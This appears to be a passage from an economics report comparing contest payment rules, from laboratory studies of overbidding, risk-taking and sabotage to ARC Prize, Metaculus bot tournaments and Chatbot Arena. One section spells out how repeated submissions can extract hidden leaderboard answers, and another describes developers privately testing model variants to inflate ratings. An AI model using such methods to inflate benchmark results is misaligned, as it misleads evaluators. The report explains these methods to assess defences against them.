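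Sheremeta tested how the upper limit on bids affects overbidding by changing only that limit. Four people competed for a prize of 120, and the equilibrium bid was 22.5. When participants had 60 to spend, they bid 29.3 on average, and completely random bids would have averaged 30. When they had 40, they bid 21.0 on average, and random bids would have averaged 20. The lower limit removed the overbidding even though it was far above the equilibrium bid. It also left participants with less to spend, which might itself have reduced their bids.

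The same model predicts more overbidding in larger groups, because the equilibrium bid falls as contestants join while the average random bid stays the same.

These mistakes cost the person making them little. In a lottery contest with four contestants and a prize of 100, a contestant who doubles their spending from 18.75 to 37.5 while the others stay in equilibrium still expects a profit of 2.5, down from 6.25. Losses are larger when everyone overbids.

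Wrong guesses about rivals are a less likely explanation for overbidding. In a lottery contest with constant costs, the best choice is never to spend more than a quarter of the prize, whatever the rivals spend. With two contestants, the equilibrium is a quarter of the prize, so no belief about the other person can justify overbidding. People also overbid when they can see a rival's choice before making their own.

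Chowdhury and colleagues found that the mistake model fits behavior much better for proportional prizes than for lotteries. With rising costs, it fits the proportional-prize contest almost perfectly. For the lottery with the same costs, it predicts that the most common effort will be below 15, but most people chose between 20 and 30. Something besides random error, such as the wish to win, seems to raise effort when there is a single winner.

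### What experience and feedback change

Practice reduces overbidding but rarely removes it. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, average effort fell during the first 15 rounds and then showed no clear trend, but it stayed above the equilibrium level. Chowdhury and Marini estimate that overbidding is about 45 percentage points higher when people compete only once than when they play repeatedly against changing opponents.

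It is hard to learn how much to bid in a lottery, because someone who spends far too much may win and make a large profit, while someone who spends the right amount will usually lose. Sheremeta reports that people tend to raise their bids after a win, even though the win was partly luck. With a proportional prize, participants see more directly what each additional unit of effort earns.

Masiliūnas (2023), in *Learning in rent-seeking contests with payoff risk and foregone payoff information*, tested this explanation by removing two obstacles to learning. He took the luck out of the payment, and he showed participants what other choices would have earned, since opponents' changing choices make rounds hard to compare. Average behavior matched the equilibrium only when he removed both obstacles. This is strong evidence that much overbidding comes from poor information rather than a fixed taste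 for competition.

Other conditions also lowered bids. In experiments that Sheremeta reviewed, pairs who decided on a bid together bid 25% less than individuals. People who had earned their starting money bid less than people who had been given it. When two contestants could talk to each other, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing.

### From students to companies

The stakes in these experiments are very small. In Cason and colleagues' 2020 experiment, a prize of 100 francs was worth $2.50, and participants were paid for only six of their 60 rounds. Suppose both players in the lottery chose an effort of 51, close to the average. If one player cut back to 35, the best reply ignoring the random factor, that player's expected profit would rise by about 4 francs. Given the one-in-ten chance that the round counted, this gain was worth about one cent.

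A company has much more at stake than a participant in these experiments, and it can assign a team to the decision. Higher stakes, group decisions and experience should all reduce overbidding, but other conditions could increase it. An AI developer releases a major model only a few times a year, so it gets much less practice than a student who plays 60 rounds in an afternoon, and it can't see what a different budget would have earned. Managers who spend investors' money may also resemble the participants who received their money as a gift, although these experiments didn't test managers.

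The experiments are more useful for comparing payment rules than for predicting how much competitors will spend. The same people faced the same prize and costs under each rule, so differences in their average effort must come from the rule. This supports the conclusion that a winner-take-all prize can attract more spending than a shared prize even when theory predicts no difference, but it gives no reason to expect AI companies to overspend by 72%.

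Effort in most of these experiments is also a payment that produces nothing, so overbidding is pure waste. But some of what AI developers spend improves their models, so users may benefit from a contest even if the developers lose money on it. Laboratory participants can't choose between improving a product and improving only its score, so their bids don't show which of the two a larger prize would encourage.

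## Human evidence on risk-taking, cheating and sabotage

Participants in the overbidding experiments could choose only how much to spend. Other experiments let people choose how much risk to take or give them a chance to harm a rival's work. Some of these include absolute scoring, so they show what changes when people start competing. Others only compare tournaments with each other, or leaders with people who are behind.

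### Gambling for a single prize

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, tested whether people take more risk for a winner-take-all prize than under absolute scoring. The working-paper version, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), describes nine rounds of a simple betting game with 280 students in Norway. In each round, a student received 100 units of experimental money and chose how much to bet. The student lost the stake two times out of three and otherwise gained 2.5 times the stake, so a bet of 100 gained about 17 on average.

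Under absolute scoring, 160 students kept what they earned. The other 120 competed in groups of three, where only the student with the most money after nine rounds won a prize, worth about $108. Average earnings were similar under both rules. Half the students under each rule placed a bet every round and saw the result at once. The other half chose one bet for three rounds at a time and saw the results only after the third. The table shows the average bet.

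| Feedback | Absolute scoring | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| After every round | 49.2 | 59.9 |
| After every three rounds | 59.1 | 54.7 |

When students got feedback after every round, they bet about a fifth more in the tournament. When feedback was less frequent, they bet slightly less in the tournament, but the difference over all nine rounds was not statistically significant. The single prize therefore increased risk-taking only when students could follow the results closely.

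Under absolute scoring, people usually bet less when they see every result, because frequent small losses discourage them. The working paper reports that the tournament reversed this effect. The published version reports that the effect disappeared, with only a tendency in the opposite direction.

For most of the game, students who competed over blocks of three rounds bet less than those who competed over single rounds, the opposite of what simple theory predicted. If three players care only about winning the next round, there is an equilibrium where nobody bets anything. If they bet for three rounds at once and care only about winning that block, the only equilibrium is for everyone to bet everything.

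As predicted, students who were behind bet more than the leaders, and they bet more the further behind they were. This may be why feedback mattered, since people can't react to being behind until they know about it.

In *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), the same researchers set up tournaments where the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants followed that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took significantly less risk when there were fewer contestants, or when they no longer saw what each round's winner had done. In a large group, the winner is often someone who took a big risk and got lucky, so copying winners can be a mistake. The experiment compares tournaments only with one another, so it can't show how much risk the same people would have taken for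 a proportional prize or under absolute scoring.

How much risk makes sense also depends on whether the contestants' gambles succeed or fail together. Suppose one contestant leads by 5 points, and a gamble is equally likely to add or subtract 10. If only the trailing contestant gambles, each wins half the time. If both gamble independently, the leader wins 75% of the time. If both use the same method, which works for both or for neither, the leader always wins. A leader can therefore protect a small lead by copying the rival's gamble. A lead of more than 20 points is safe whether or not either contestant gambles.

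In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) modeled two-person tournaments with different leads and different correlations between gambles, then ran a laboratory experiment. Participants mostly behaved as the model predicted. This study, too, covers only tournaments.

Some risk-taking in contests may have little to do with competition. In a laboratory test of Seel and Strack's gambling model, people gambled at a loss, and their losses were largest when the bets were moderately unfavorable, as the model predicted. But the same people behaved much the same when there was no contest, so their losses are not strong evidence that a single prize causes gambling.

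### A ranking with no money attached

People in a tournament may take risks to win the prize or simply to rank above others. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) separated these motives in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* by showing some participants a ranking that did not affect their pay.

The most detailed numbers come from Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), an early draft reporting an experiment with 204 finance professionals and 432 students. Each professional started with 90 euros and divided the money between a safe and a risky asset in eight rounds. The safe asset returned 1.5% per round, and the risky one returned 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. Participants could borrow at the safe rate to put up to 200% of their money into the risky asset. Students played for a third of the stakes.

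The researchers assigned people to groups of six under one of three conditions:

- In the baseline, participants earned whatever their investments were worth at the end, and they learned nothing about the others. This is absolute scoring.
- In the ranking condition, the pay was the same, but after each round participants saw an anonymous table of everyone's wealth and rank.
- In the tournament, they saw the same table, and the top three divided the group's total final wealth. First place received half, second a third and third a sixth, while the bottom three got nothing.

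To keep the stakes high, the researchers paid out the result to a randomly chosen fifth of participants. The table shows the average percentage of their money that participants put into the risky asset.

| Participants | Absolute scoring | Absolute scoring with a ranking | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 87.8 | 104.1 | 110.8 |
| Students | 74.0 | 76.9 | 104.5 |

The professionals took more risk when they saw a ranking, and adding prize money made no statistically significant difference. The students took more risk only when money depended on the ranking, and then they took almost as much as the professionals.

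The ranking increased risk-taking mainly among professionals who were behind. In the ranking condition, professionals in first place invested about 95% in the risky asset, the same as in the baseline. Those in the bottom half invested between 116% and 120%, around 30 percentage points more than people in the baseline who had the same rank but couldn't see it. The published version, with 252 professionals in this experiment, also attributes the effect of the unpaid ranking to people who were behind.

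At the end, the researchers asked participants how important it was to them to be the best at what they do, on a scale from 1 to 7. The professionals averaged 5.6 and the students 4.8. Professionals put about ten percentage points more into the risky asset for each extra point on that scale. The experiment doesn't show whether finance attracts competitive people or makes people competitive.

The risky asset also had the higher average return, so taking more risk wasn't necessarily a mistake. Raising its share of the portfolio from 87.8% to 104.1% increased the expected return per round from about 3.3% to 3.7% and the standard deviation from about 14% to 17%. Many investors would accept that trade-off. It is a milder gamble than giving up average performance for a chance at first place.

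A later experiment by the same team removed the financial reason to take risks. In *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2020), 805 finance professionals chose between a certain $2.25 and a lottery that paid $9 three quarters of the time and lost $18 otherwise. Both options were worth $2.25 on average, and rank had no effect on pay. The computer assigned each person's starting wealth and rank at random, so neither skill nor earlier choices could explain a difference between ranks. The safe option covered half the gap to the next rank, while winning the lottery covered two ranks.

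Professionals who started further behind took more risk, both for themselves and for clients, even though the clients had put in their own money and agreed to cover any losses. There was weak evidence that the effect was smaller when the professional earned a flat fee. Poorer participants usually take less risk in experiments, so starting with less wealth should have led those at the bottom to take less risk.

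An organizer may control the prize but not people's wish to be first, so replacing a winner-take-all prize with absolute scoring could have little effect on competitive people if the organizer still publishes a leaderboard. No experiment discussed here compared risk-taking between a group offered a proportional prize and a group offered a single prize, so the claim that proportional prizes discourage gambling rests mainly on theory.

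### The dispute over fund managers

Mutual fund managers usually earn more when their funds grow, and new money goes disproportionately to the funds that rank highest at the end of the year. A manager who is behind in July therefore has a reason to take more risk in the hope of catching up by December.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds with poor results by the middle of the year tended to increase the volatility of their returns more than funds with good results did. Economists have cited the paper ever since as evidence that tournaments cause competitors to take more risk.

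The result depends on how one measures volatility. A half-year contains only six monthly returns but more than 120 daily ones, so daily data give much more precise estimates. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) used daily returns and found that the difference between losing and winning funds disappeared.

Busse traced the conflict to a bias in the monthly estimates. A fund's returns on successive days are correlated. If good days tend to follow good days, gains and losses build up, and monthly returns vary more than daily returns would suggest. Monthly volatility can then change between the two halves of a year even if no manager decided to take more risk.

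Researchers have also measured risk from what funds owned instead of inferring it from a short series of returns. In monthly holdings from 1994 to 2005, successful funds increased their risk after the first part of the year and unsuccessful funds reduced theirs, the opposite of the original result. A manager who fears being fired after a bad year might well behave this way.

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) re-examined the question using daily data from 1999 to 2022, focusing on the leading funds. Their behavior matters because the original test compared losers with winners. If both groups take more risk, that test shows no difference, even though the losers are gambling.

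The evidence from funds is therefore too mixed to confirm the laboratory results. It also lacks a comparison group, because all these managers competed for the same investors and none worked under absolute scoring or for a proportional prize.

### Weightlifters who announce their risks

Weightlifting makes risk easier to measure because athletes must announce each weight before attempting it. They get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts toward their total. A heavier weight is worth more if they lift it, but they are more likely to fail. Rewards rise very steeply near the top because of medals and sponsorship.

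Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analyzed 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They could compare the same athlete's choices at different ranks because an athlete's rank often changed several times during a competition.

Athletes in sixth place announced weights 1.8 kilograms heavier than they did in first place, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place the announced weights fell, and beyond 17th place they were no heavier than the leader's.

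In the finance experiments, by contrast, the people furthest behind took about as much risk as anyone. But those groups had only six members, so nobody was in a position like 17th place, where athletes have almost no chance of a medal whatever weight they choose and so have little to gain from a large gamble. If AI developers respond as the athletes did, a prize for first place would encourage gambling mainly among the leader's closest rivals, not in the middle of the table.

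Athletes were also at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when they ranked sixth than when they ranked first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that nerves were the cause, since failures were also more common at prestigious and closely fought competitions. But other research on competitive lifting suggests that pressure from lower-ranked rivals slightly increases the chance of success.

These athletes all competed under the same kind of reward, so the data show how behavior changes with rank within a tournament, but not what the athletes would have attempted if they had earned a fixed amount per kilogram.

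### Sabotage and cheating

Contestants can also win dishonestly, either by inflating their own results or by damaging a rival's. The payment rule affects these two temptations differently. In the earlier example, models A, B and C score 72, 70 and 58, and the prize is 100, or 0.50 per point under absolute scoring. Suppose B's developer can either add three false points to B's score or take three points off A's.

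| Rule | B's honest payment | B inflates its own score | B lowers A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional prize | 35 | 36 | 35.5 |
| Absolute scoring | 35 | 36.5 | 35 |

Sabotage decides the contest under winner-take-all, but it adds very little reward under a proportional prize and none under absolute scoring. Inflating a score increases the reward under all three rules. The increase is slightly larger under absolute scoring than under the proportional prize, because B keeps the full value of the false points instead of a share of a fixed pool.

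C is too far behind for three false points to win it the whole prize, but they would earn it 1.5 under absolute scoring. A single prize may therefore tempt close rivals to cheat, while absolute scoring gives everyone a small reason to exaggerate.

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, studied sabotage among people doing real work, comparing a tournament with a piece rate, which is a form of absolute scoring. Workers judged each other's output and could sabotage a competitor through "office politics", by marking their work down unfairly.

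The tournament increased effort only when workers could not rate each other. When they could, they undermined their competitors more, and the tournament no longer produced more effort than the piece rate. This may be because workers expected sabotage and so had less reason to work hard for a prize that a rival's unfair rating could take away.

The working paper by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) reports that work also tended to become more careless under the tournament. An independent auditor rated the work, and the tournament's effect on output shrank further when the researchers adjusted for those ratings. A sponsor who counted only finished pieces would therefore have overestimated its effect.

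These findings support absolute scoring when competitors can influence each other's results. They are less relevant to a benchmark with an answer key, where one developer can't easily lower another's score. An arena that relies on votes is closer to the experiment, because rivals and their supporters can vote.

The evidence on cheating is weaker, and much of it is about rank rather than prize money. Kirchler and colleagues cite an experiment, *The dark side of competition for status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2014), which found that telling people their rank promoted unethical behavior. They also cite *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014), which found that finance professionals cheated more after being reminded of their profession.

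Neither experiment compares cheating for a tournament prize with cheating under pay per unit. They suggest that a ranking or a competitive culture can encourage dishonesty, but they don't show how much a prize for first place adds. Absolute scoring removes the benefit of harming a rival, but the arithmetic above gives no reason to assume it would make people honest, so a sponsor still has to check the results it pays for.

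## Prize competitions for models and algorithms

Organizers of machine-learning prize competitions test every entry on data that competitors can't see. Competitors develop a model on public examples and submit it, or its answers, to a platform such as Kaggle, which computes a score. During the competition, a public leaderboard shows scores on one hidden set of questions. The final ranking uses a different hidden set, so a team that has only adapted to the public leaderboard should lose its advantage.

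In 2009, Netflix awarded a winner-take-all prize of $1 million for a program that predicted how customers would rate films. Two teams had the same error on the final test to four decimal places, and Netflix paid the whole amount to the team that had submitted about 20 minutes earlier. A proportional prize would have given each about $500,000.

### How repeated submissions reveal hidden answers

Every score on a public leaderboard reveals a little about the hidden answers. Suppose a team submits 100 sets of random guesses to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The sets will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and the best will score about 54%.

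The team can raise its public leaderboard score by combining its guesses. It first reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that each of the 100 sets is right slightly more than half the time. It then answers each question with the majority answer across the sets. This scores about 60% on the public leaderboard, or about 79% with 1,000 sets, but the team still scores 50% on the final test.

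Limits on submissions slow the gains a team can make by combining random guesses. In *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, AIcrowd announced a cut from 50 submissions per team per day to 10 for a 2026 contest. In the example, that would reduce a team's possible gain in one day from about 7 points to 3.

The Ladder, a scoring rule from 2015, limits how much teams can learn from their scores. The organizer publishes a new score only when an entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is five points and the team's best is 50%, a set of random guesses has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a new score. A team that submitted 100 such sets would usually learn nothing it could use to combine them into a higher-scoring entry. But honest teams get no feedback on improvements smaller than the margin.

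### Hidden tests for language models

These defenses suit contests in which everyone trains on data from the organizer. Many competitors now start from a language model that another company trained on data the competitors can't inspect. If that data included the test questions or close copies of them, limiting submissions doesn't help, because the model could give memorized answers on the team's first submission.

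ARC Prize, an annual competition, tries to avoid this with new puzzles from ARC-AGI, a family of benchmarks devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. In ARC-AGI-2, a program has to work out how one colored grid turns into another and apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 puts the program into small video games without giving it the rules or the goal.

ARC Prize runs entries on Kaggle without internet access, which keeps the puzzles off AI companies' servers, where they might end up in training data. But this also excludes the strongest commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves. A $700,000 prize required the same score, but nobody won it.

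Limits on computing also affect what competitors work on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open model with 176 billion parameters and had to run on four modest graphics processors for at most twelve hours. Much of the work went into shrinking the model by removing some parts and storing others with less precision. That helps users who need models that are cheap to run, but some of the effort may be useful only on the competition's hardware.

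Frieder's entries scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on that for ARC-AGI-3. Another team, Tufa Labs, won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a lower score, 72.56%. If the final games were different, the gap could come from their difficulty or from luck, as well as from adaptation to the public leaderboard. Another competitor told ARC Prize that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

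### How ARC Prize divides $2 million

ARC Prize uses several payment rules. The table adds up the amounts in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* and *Paper Prize* for 2026.

| What earns the money | Amount available |
|---|---|
| A high rank, by score or by quality of paper | $500,000 |
| Being first to score 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | $150,000 |
| Being first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | $700,000 |
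| The best write-up of an ARC-AGI-2 solution | $275,000 |
| A paper above a fixed quality mark | $375,000 |

None of this money is proportional to the score. The ranked prizes for ARC-AGI-2 are fairly flat, falling from $75,000 for first place to $15,000 for eighth. An earlier version of ARC Prize's rules offered $425,000 for first place, $50,000 for second and $5,000 for fifth, the last paid place.

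The change cut the extra prize money for finishing first instead of second from $375,000 to $25,000. In the leaderboard models described earlier, this gives the runner-up less incentive to train specifically for the benchmark. But the prize for the last paid place rose from $5,000 to $15,000, which gives teams just outside the prizes more incentive to do so.

The prizes for reaching 85% and 100% depend only on a team's own score, but they can still encourage risk because the full amount is paid at a single threshold. Suppose a team's ARC-AGI-2 entry will score 80% on average, with normally distributed scores. If the standard deviation is two percentage points, the entry has a 0.6% chance of reaching 85%, so the expected value of the $150,000 bonus is about $900. A riskier method with the same average and a standard deviation of five points raises the chance to 16% and the expected value to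 about $24,000. For a team that averages 90%, the same switch lowers the chance from 99% to 84%, so the bonus favors the safer method.

An entry to ARC-AGI-2 submits two answers to each puzzle and gets credit if either is correct, so its score can overstate how often its best guess is right. If its best guess is right on 60% of puzzles and its second guess is right on another 25%, it scores 85%, but a user who needs a single answer would get the right one only 60% of the time. Competitors gain by making the second guess different from the first, even when they have little confidence in it.

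ARC Prize has also changed who can share a reward. In 2025, it promised to divide the main prize among up to five teams that scored above 85%, but none did. The 2026 rules promised the bonus to the first eligible solution, so the second team to reach the target would get nothing. Yet Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% and shared the $150,000. The general rules let ARC Prize issue more or fewer awards than planned, so competitors couldn't be certain whether the reward would be shared.

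One person received a large payout even though the prizes were flat. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 ranking with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the Grand Prize, which goes to the best write-up under the rules. Faisal reports that Chen received about $450,000 of the nearly $1 million that ARC Prize awarded. Because one entrant can win several awards, payments are more concentrated than the ranked prizes alone suggest.

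Participation also grew, from 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in the 2025 competition (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) to 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the two 2026 competitions. Entries per team rose only from about 10 to 12, so most of the growth came from new teams. The prize rules may have attracted some of them, but ARC Prize also added a competition, and open models improved greatly during the year. Without a comparison group, these numbers can't show which prize rule works best.

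Papers give smaller teams another way to win a prize. A paper must describe an approach that its authors have also submitted as code, but the code doesn't need to score highly. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It had no realistic chance of a ranked prize in 2026, although that score would have looked impressive a year earlier. Submissions to the paper track rose from 90 in 2025 to 708 in 2026.

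### Paying competitors to share their methods

Competitors normally keep their methods secret until a contest ends, but ARC Prize pays them to publish early. The ARC-AGI-3 competition offered $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500 to the top three teams on each of two dates during 2026, but only if they made their code public.

Publishing helps rivals catch up, so the leader has to weigh the $25,000 early prize against the risk of a lower final rank. Final first place pays $40,000 and second place pays $15,000, so even if publishing were certain to drop the leader from first to second, the early prize would cover the $25,000 loss. This calculation leaves out the $700,000 prize for a perfect score, which matters little to a team with almost no chance of winning it.

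Tufa Labs took the first of these early prizes and published its code in the summer, and it still won the final competition. A leader can therefore publish its code and stay ahead, though one case isn't enough to conclude that publishing is harmless.

Copying also makes entries more alike. The second- and third-place entries in the first round both used Google's Gemma-4-31B model and started from the same official template. The third-place team had added several features but turned them off for its best run. ARC Prize therefore paid $12,500 for two similar designs. It accepts this and advises newcomers to copy an existing entry and improve it, but a sponsor who wanted a variety of methods would need a different rule.

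### Metaculus's squared scores

The forecasting platform Metaculus pays developers of AI bots that forecast real events without human help. Its payment scheme looks proportional. The platform's *FutureEval* offers $175,000 a year, mostly through $50,000 tournaments that each last about four months.

A bot's Peer score on each question is the average difference between its logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. The logarithmic score, like the quadratic score, is a proper scoring rule. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so each bot is scored relative to the others.

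Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the payment rule. A forecaster whose total Peer score is positive receives

(total score)² / (sum of all positive total scores, each squared)

of the prize money. Forecasters with negative totals receive nothing. In the general prize formula this is an exponent of 2, so the payment is steeper than a proportional prize.

In one bot tournament on Metaculus, the leader's score was 1.47 times the runner-up's, but its prize was 2.16 times as large. The 13 highest-ranked prizewinners received a total of $29,919. The table compares what some of them received with what they would have received if Metaculus had divided the same money in proportion to their scores.

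| Rank | Total score | Actual prize | Proportional prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,020 | $9,658 | $5,663 |
| 2 | 2,737 | $4,477 | $3,856 |
| 5 | 2,354 | $3,312 | $3,316 |
| 9 | 1,267 | $959 | $1,785 |
| 18 | 399 | $95 | $562 |

Squaring also changes who benefits most from improving. If the other scores had stayed the same, 100 extra points would have earned the leader about $324 and the bot in 18th place $53. Under proportional payment, they would have earned the leader about $114 and the 18th-place bot $138.

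### Why Metaculus changed its payment rule

Until March 2024, Metaculus used a much steeper formula. It multiplied the exponential of each forecaster's total score by the share of the tournament for which they had forecasts in place, then divided the prize money in proportion to the results. A forecaster who finished five points ahead of another with the same coverage received about 148 times as much. Adding questions widened the gaps between total scores, so a long tournament could become almost winner-take-all even though the formula nominally shared the prize.

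Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* explains how Metaculus replaced its old rule for dividing prize money. Metaculus calculated how several rules would have divided the money in past tournaments. Simple proportional payment would have given every forecaster a very small amount, and Metaculus wanted to reward the best ones more. The old rule gave an average of 41% of the money to the best forecaster and 61% to the top ten. Squared Peer scores would have given them 21% and 73%, raising the share of the nine forecasters behind the winner from 20% to 52%.

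Squaring the points reduces the prize for forecasters who join late. A forecaster who joins halfway through earns about half the points of an equally good one who starts on time, and therefore about a quarter of the prize, compared with 39% under the old rule. Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with 30 questions and a prize of $1,000. One forecaster earns 40 points per question, an equally good one joins halfway through, a third earns 10 points per question, and two others have negative totals. The squared rule gives the first three $762, $190 and $48, while a proportional rule would give them $571, $286 and $143.

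Since June 2025, Metaculus has also withheld prizes below $50 and given the money to forecasters with higher scores. The third forecaster in the example would now receive nothing. The minimum saves administrative work, but it makes weak or new entrants more likely to receive nothing.

Metaculus considers the squared rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Squaring still leaves some incentive to gamble, because the average of a squared score equals the square of the average plus the variance. For a bot that expects a total of 500 points, doubling the standard deviation from 200 to 400 points raises its expected payment by about 39%, if nothing else changes. For a bot that expects 4,000 points, the same change adds less than 1%. The leaders therefore have little reason to distort their forecasts, while bots near the bottom have more reason to do so but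 less money at stake.

### Luck, copying and extra accounts

Prizes that rise more steeply with score also magnify the effect of luck. *FutureEval Spring Results* found no clear difference in skill among the top ten of the 173 bots in the spring 2026 tournament. If one of two equally skilled bots scores 10% higher by luck, it receives 21% more prize money under the squared rule, which pays in proportion to the square of the score.

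The same results offer some evidence that developers improve on the models they use. Metaculus enters simple bots that only send a prompt to a language model. The best of these finished second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that fall and 18th out of 173 the following spring. Developers' own software seems to matter more than it did in early 2025, but the best simple bot still ranked in about the top tenth of the field in both fall and spring.

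A forecaster could also earn money without adding information by copying the median of all forecasts on a question, which is usually better than most individual forecasts. Metaculus hides the median at the start of many tournament questions. Its bot tournament uses "spot" scores, which by default count only the forecast in place when Metaculus reveals the median, so a bot can't improve its score by copying the median afterward.

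Extra accounts would also be profitable. If the leader in the table had entered an exact copy and both had kept the same score, its developer's total payment would have risen from $9,658 to about $14,600. Metaculus's *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Spring 2026* therefore allows one prize-eligible bot per user, and Metaculus's general rules (2025) disqualify anyone who enters a competition more than once. These rules work only to the extent that Metaculus can tell who owns each account.

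### Sharing rewards in open networks

Some blockchain networks let anyone contribute computing power without proving who they are. Garimidi and colleagues point out that proof of work, in which computers compete for the right to add transactions to a shared record, is already a lottery contest.

For services such as networks that answer questions with AI models, they also study a rule that divides the work in proportion to

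1 / (price offered)^α,

where α sets how strongly the network favors cheap suppliers. If two suppliers ask for $1 and $2, the cheaper one gets 67% of the work with α = 1 and 94% with α = 4.

Sharing the work among suppliers costs more than giving it all to the cheapest one. In one version, the network pays suppliers the prices they ask for. Garimidi and colleagues calculate that sharing then raises the total cost of doing the work by at most 40% when α = 4 and there are 16 suppliers, none more than twice as expensive as the cheapest.

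Suppliers can exploit this rule by registering twice. With α = 1, a second account at the same price raises the cheaper supplier's share from 67% to 80%. Metaculus can disqualify a person who has two accounts, but an open network may have no way to tell that two accounts belong to the same supplier.

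## Documented distortions on public AI leaderboards

Public leaderboards usually pay no prize money, but a high rank is still valuable, so developers have a reason to make their models look better than they are. Even when nobody tries to exploit a leaderboard, luck makes the top score misleading.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose ten models would each solve 70% of all the tasks that a benchmark could include, and the benchmark tests them on 500 of those tasks. Some models will do better than others because the chosen tasks happen to suit them. This luck gives each score a standard deviation of about two percentage points. If each model's luck is independent, the highest of the ten scores averages about 73%. On 500 new tasks, the winner would average 70%.

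Each model's score is right on average, but the highest score tends to be too high because choosing it also selects for luck. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. Real models tend to fail on the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together and the bias is smaller than in this example. The bias grows with the number of closely matched models and shrinks as the benchmark gets longer, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

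Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias on 14 benchmarks. They drew many random samples of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models on each one, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for sample size, they concluded that winning scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high, with a bias above one point on seven of the benchmarks.

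One of the 14 was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Two of its 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. In the random samples, the two leaders finished first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group whose order the benchmark can't reliably determine.

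A bias of 0.9 points matters because new records often raise the top score by less than that. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were below 0.9 points. Some of those seven may reflect real progress, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues chose winners on one half of each benchmark's tasks and tested them again on the other half. On average, the winning scores were off by 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. This bias doesn't depend on any model having seen the questions, so keeping them secret wouldn't remove it.

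### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can add to this bias by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* documents this practice on Chatbot Arena. The paper discloses that its lead author, Shivalika Singh, and several co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

The researchers collected Arena match-ups from January to March 2025 and worked out which companies the anonymous models came from. They attributed 27 models to Meta, all tested in the month before it released its Llama 4 family, and ten to Google. Arena's separate image leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. The startup Reka had one, and they found none from universities.

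The paper gives conflicting estimates of how much private testing can raise a score. In one passage, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 adds about 50. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of about 64%, and a lead of 50 points to about 57%. Both estimates come from simulations, and their results depend heavily on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

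The researchers also ran a small test on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The ratings of the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 points is unsurprising. If these are the usual 95% margins, publishing the better of two identical copies would raise a rating by about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would raise it by about 22. Hays and colleagues found the same advantage in their model of clones, except that here the developer hides the lower-rated copies.

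### Arena's reply and its new rules

In a published reply, Arena objected that the researchers had themselves chosen the spread of abilities in their simulation. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that it would disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

That last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Developers can raise their ratings by publishing the best of several results because ratings have margins of error. Arena's stronger argument is that private testing also helps developers find versions that really are better, and new votes wouldn't erase that part of the gain. But a developer might instead find the version that best suits Arena's voters and is no more useful elsewhere. More votes on Arena can't distinguish this from real improvement.

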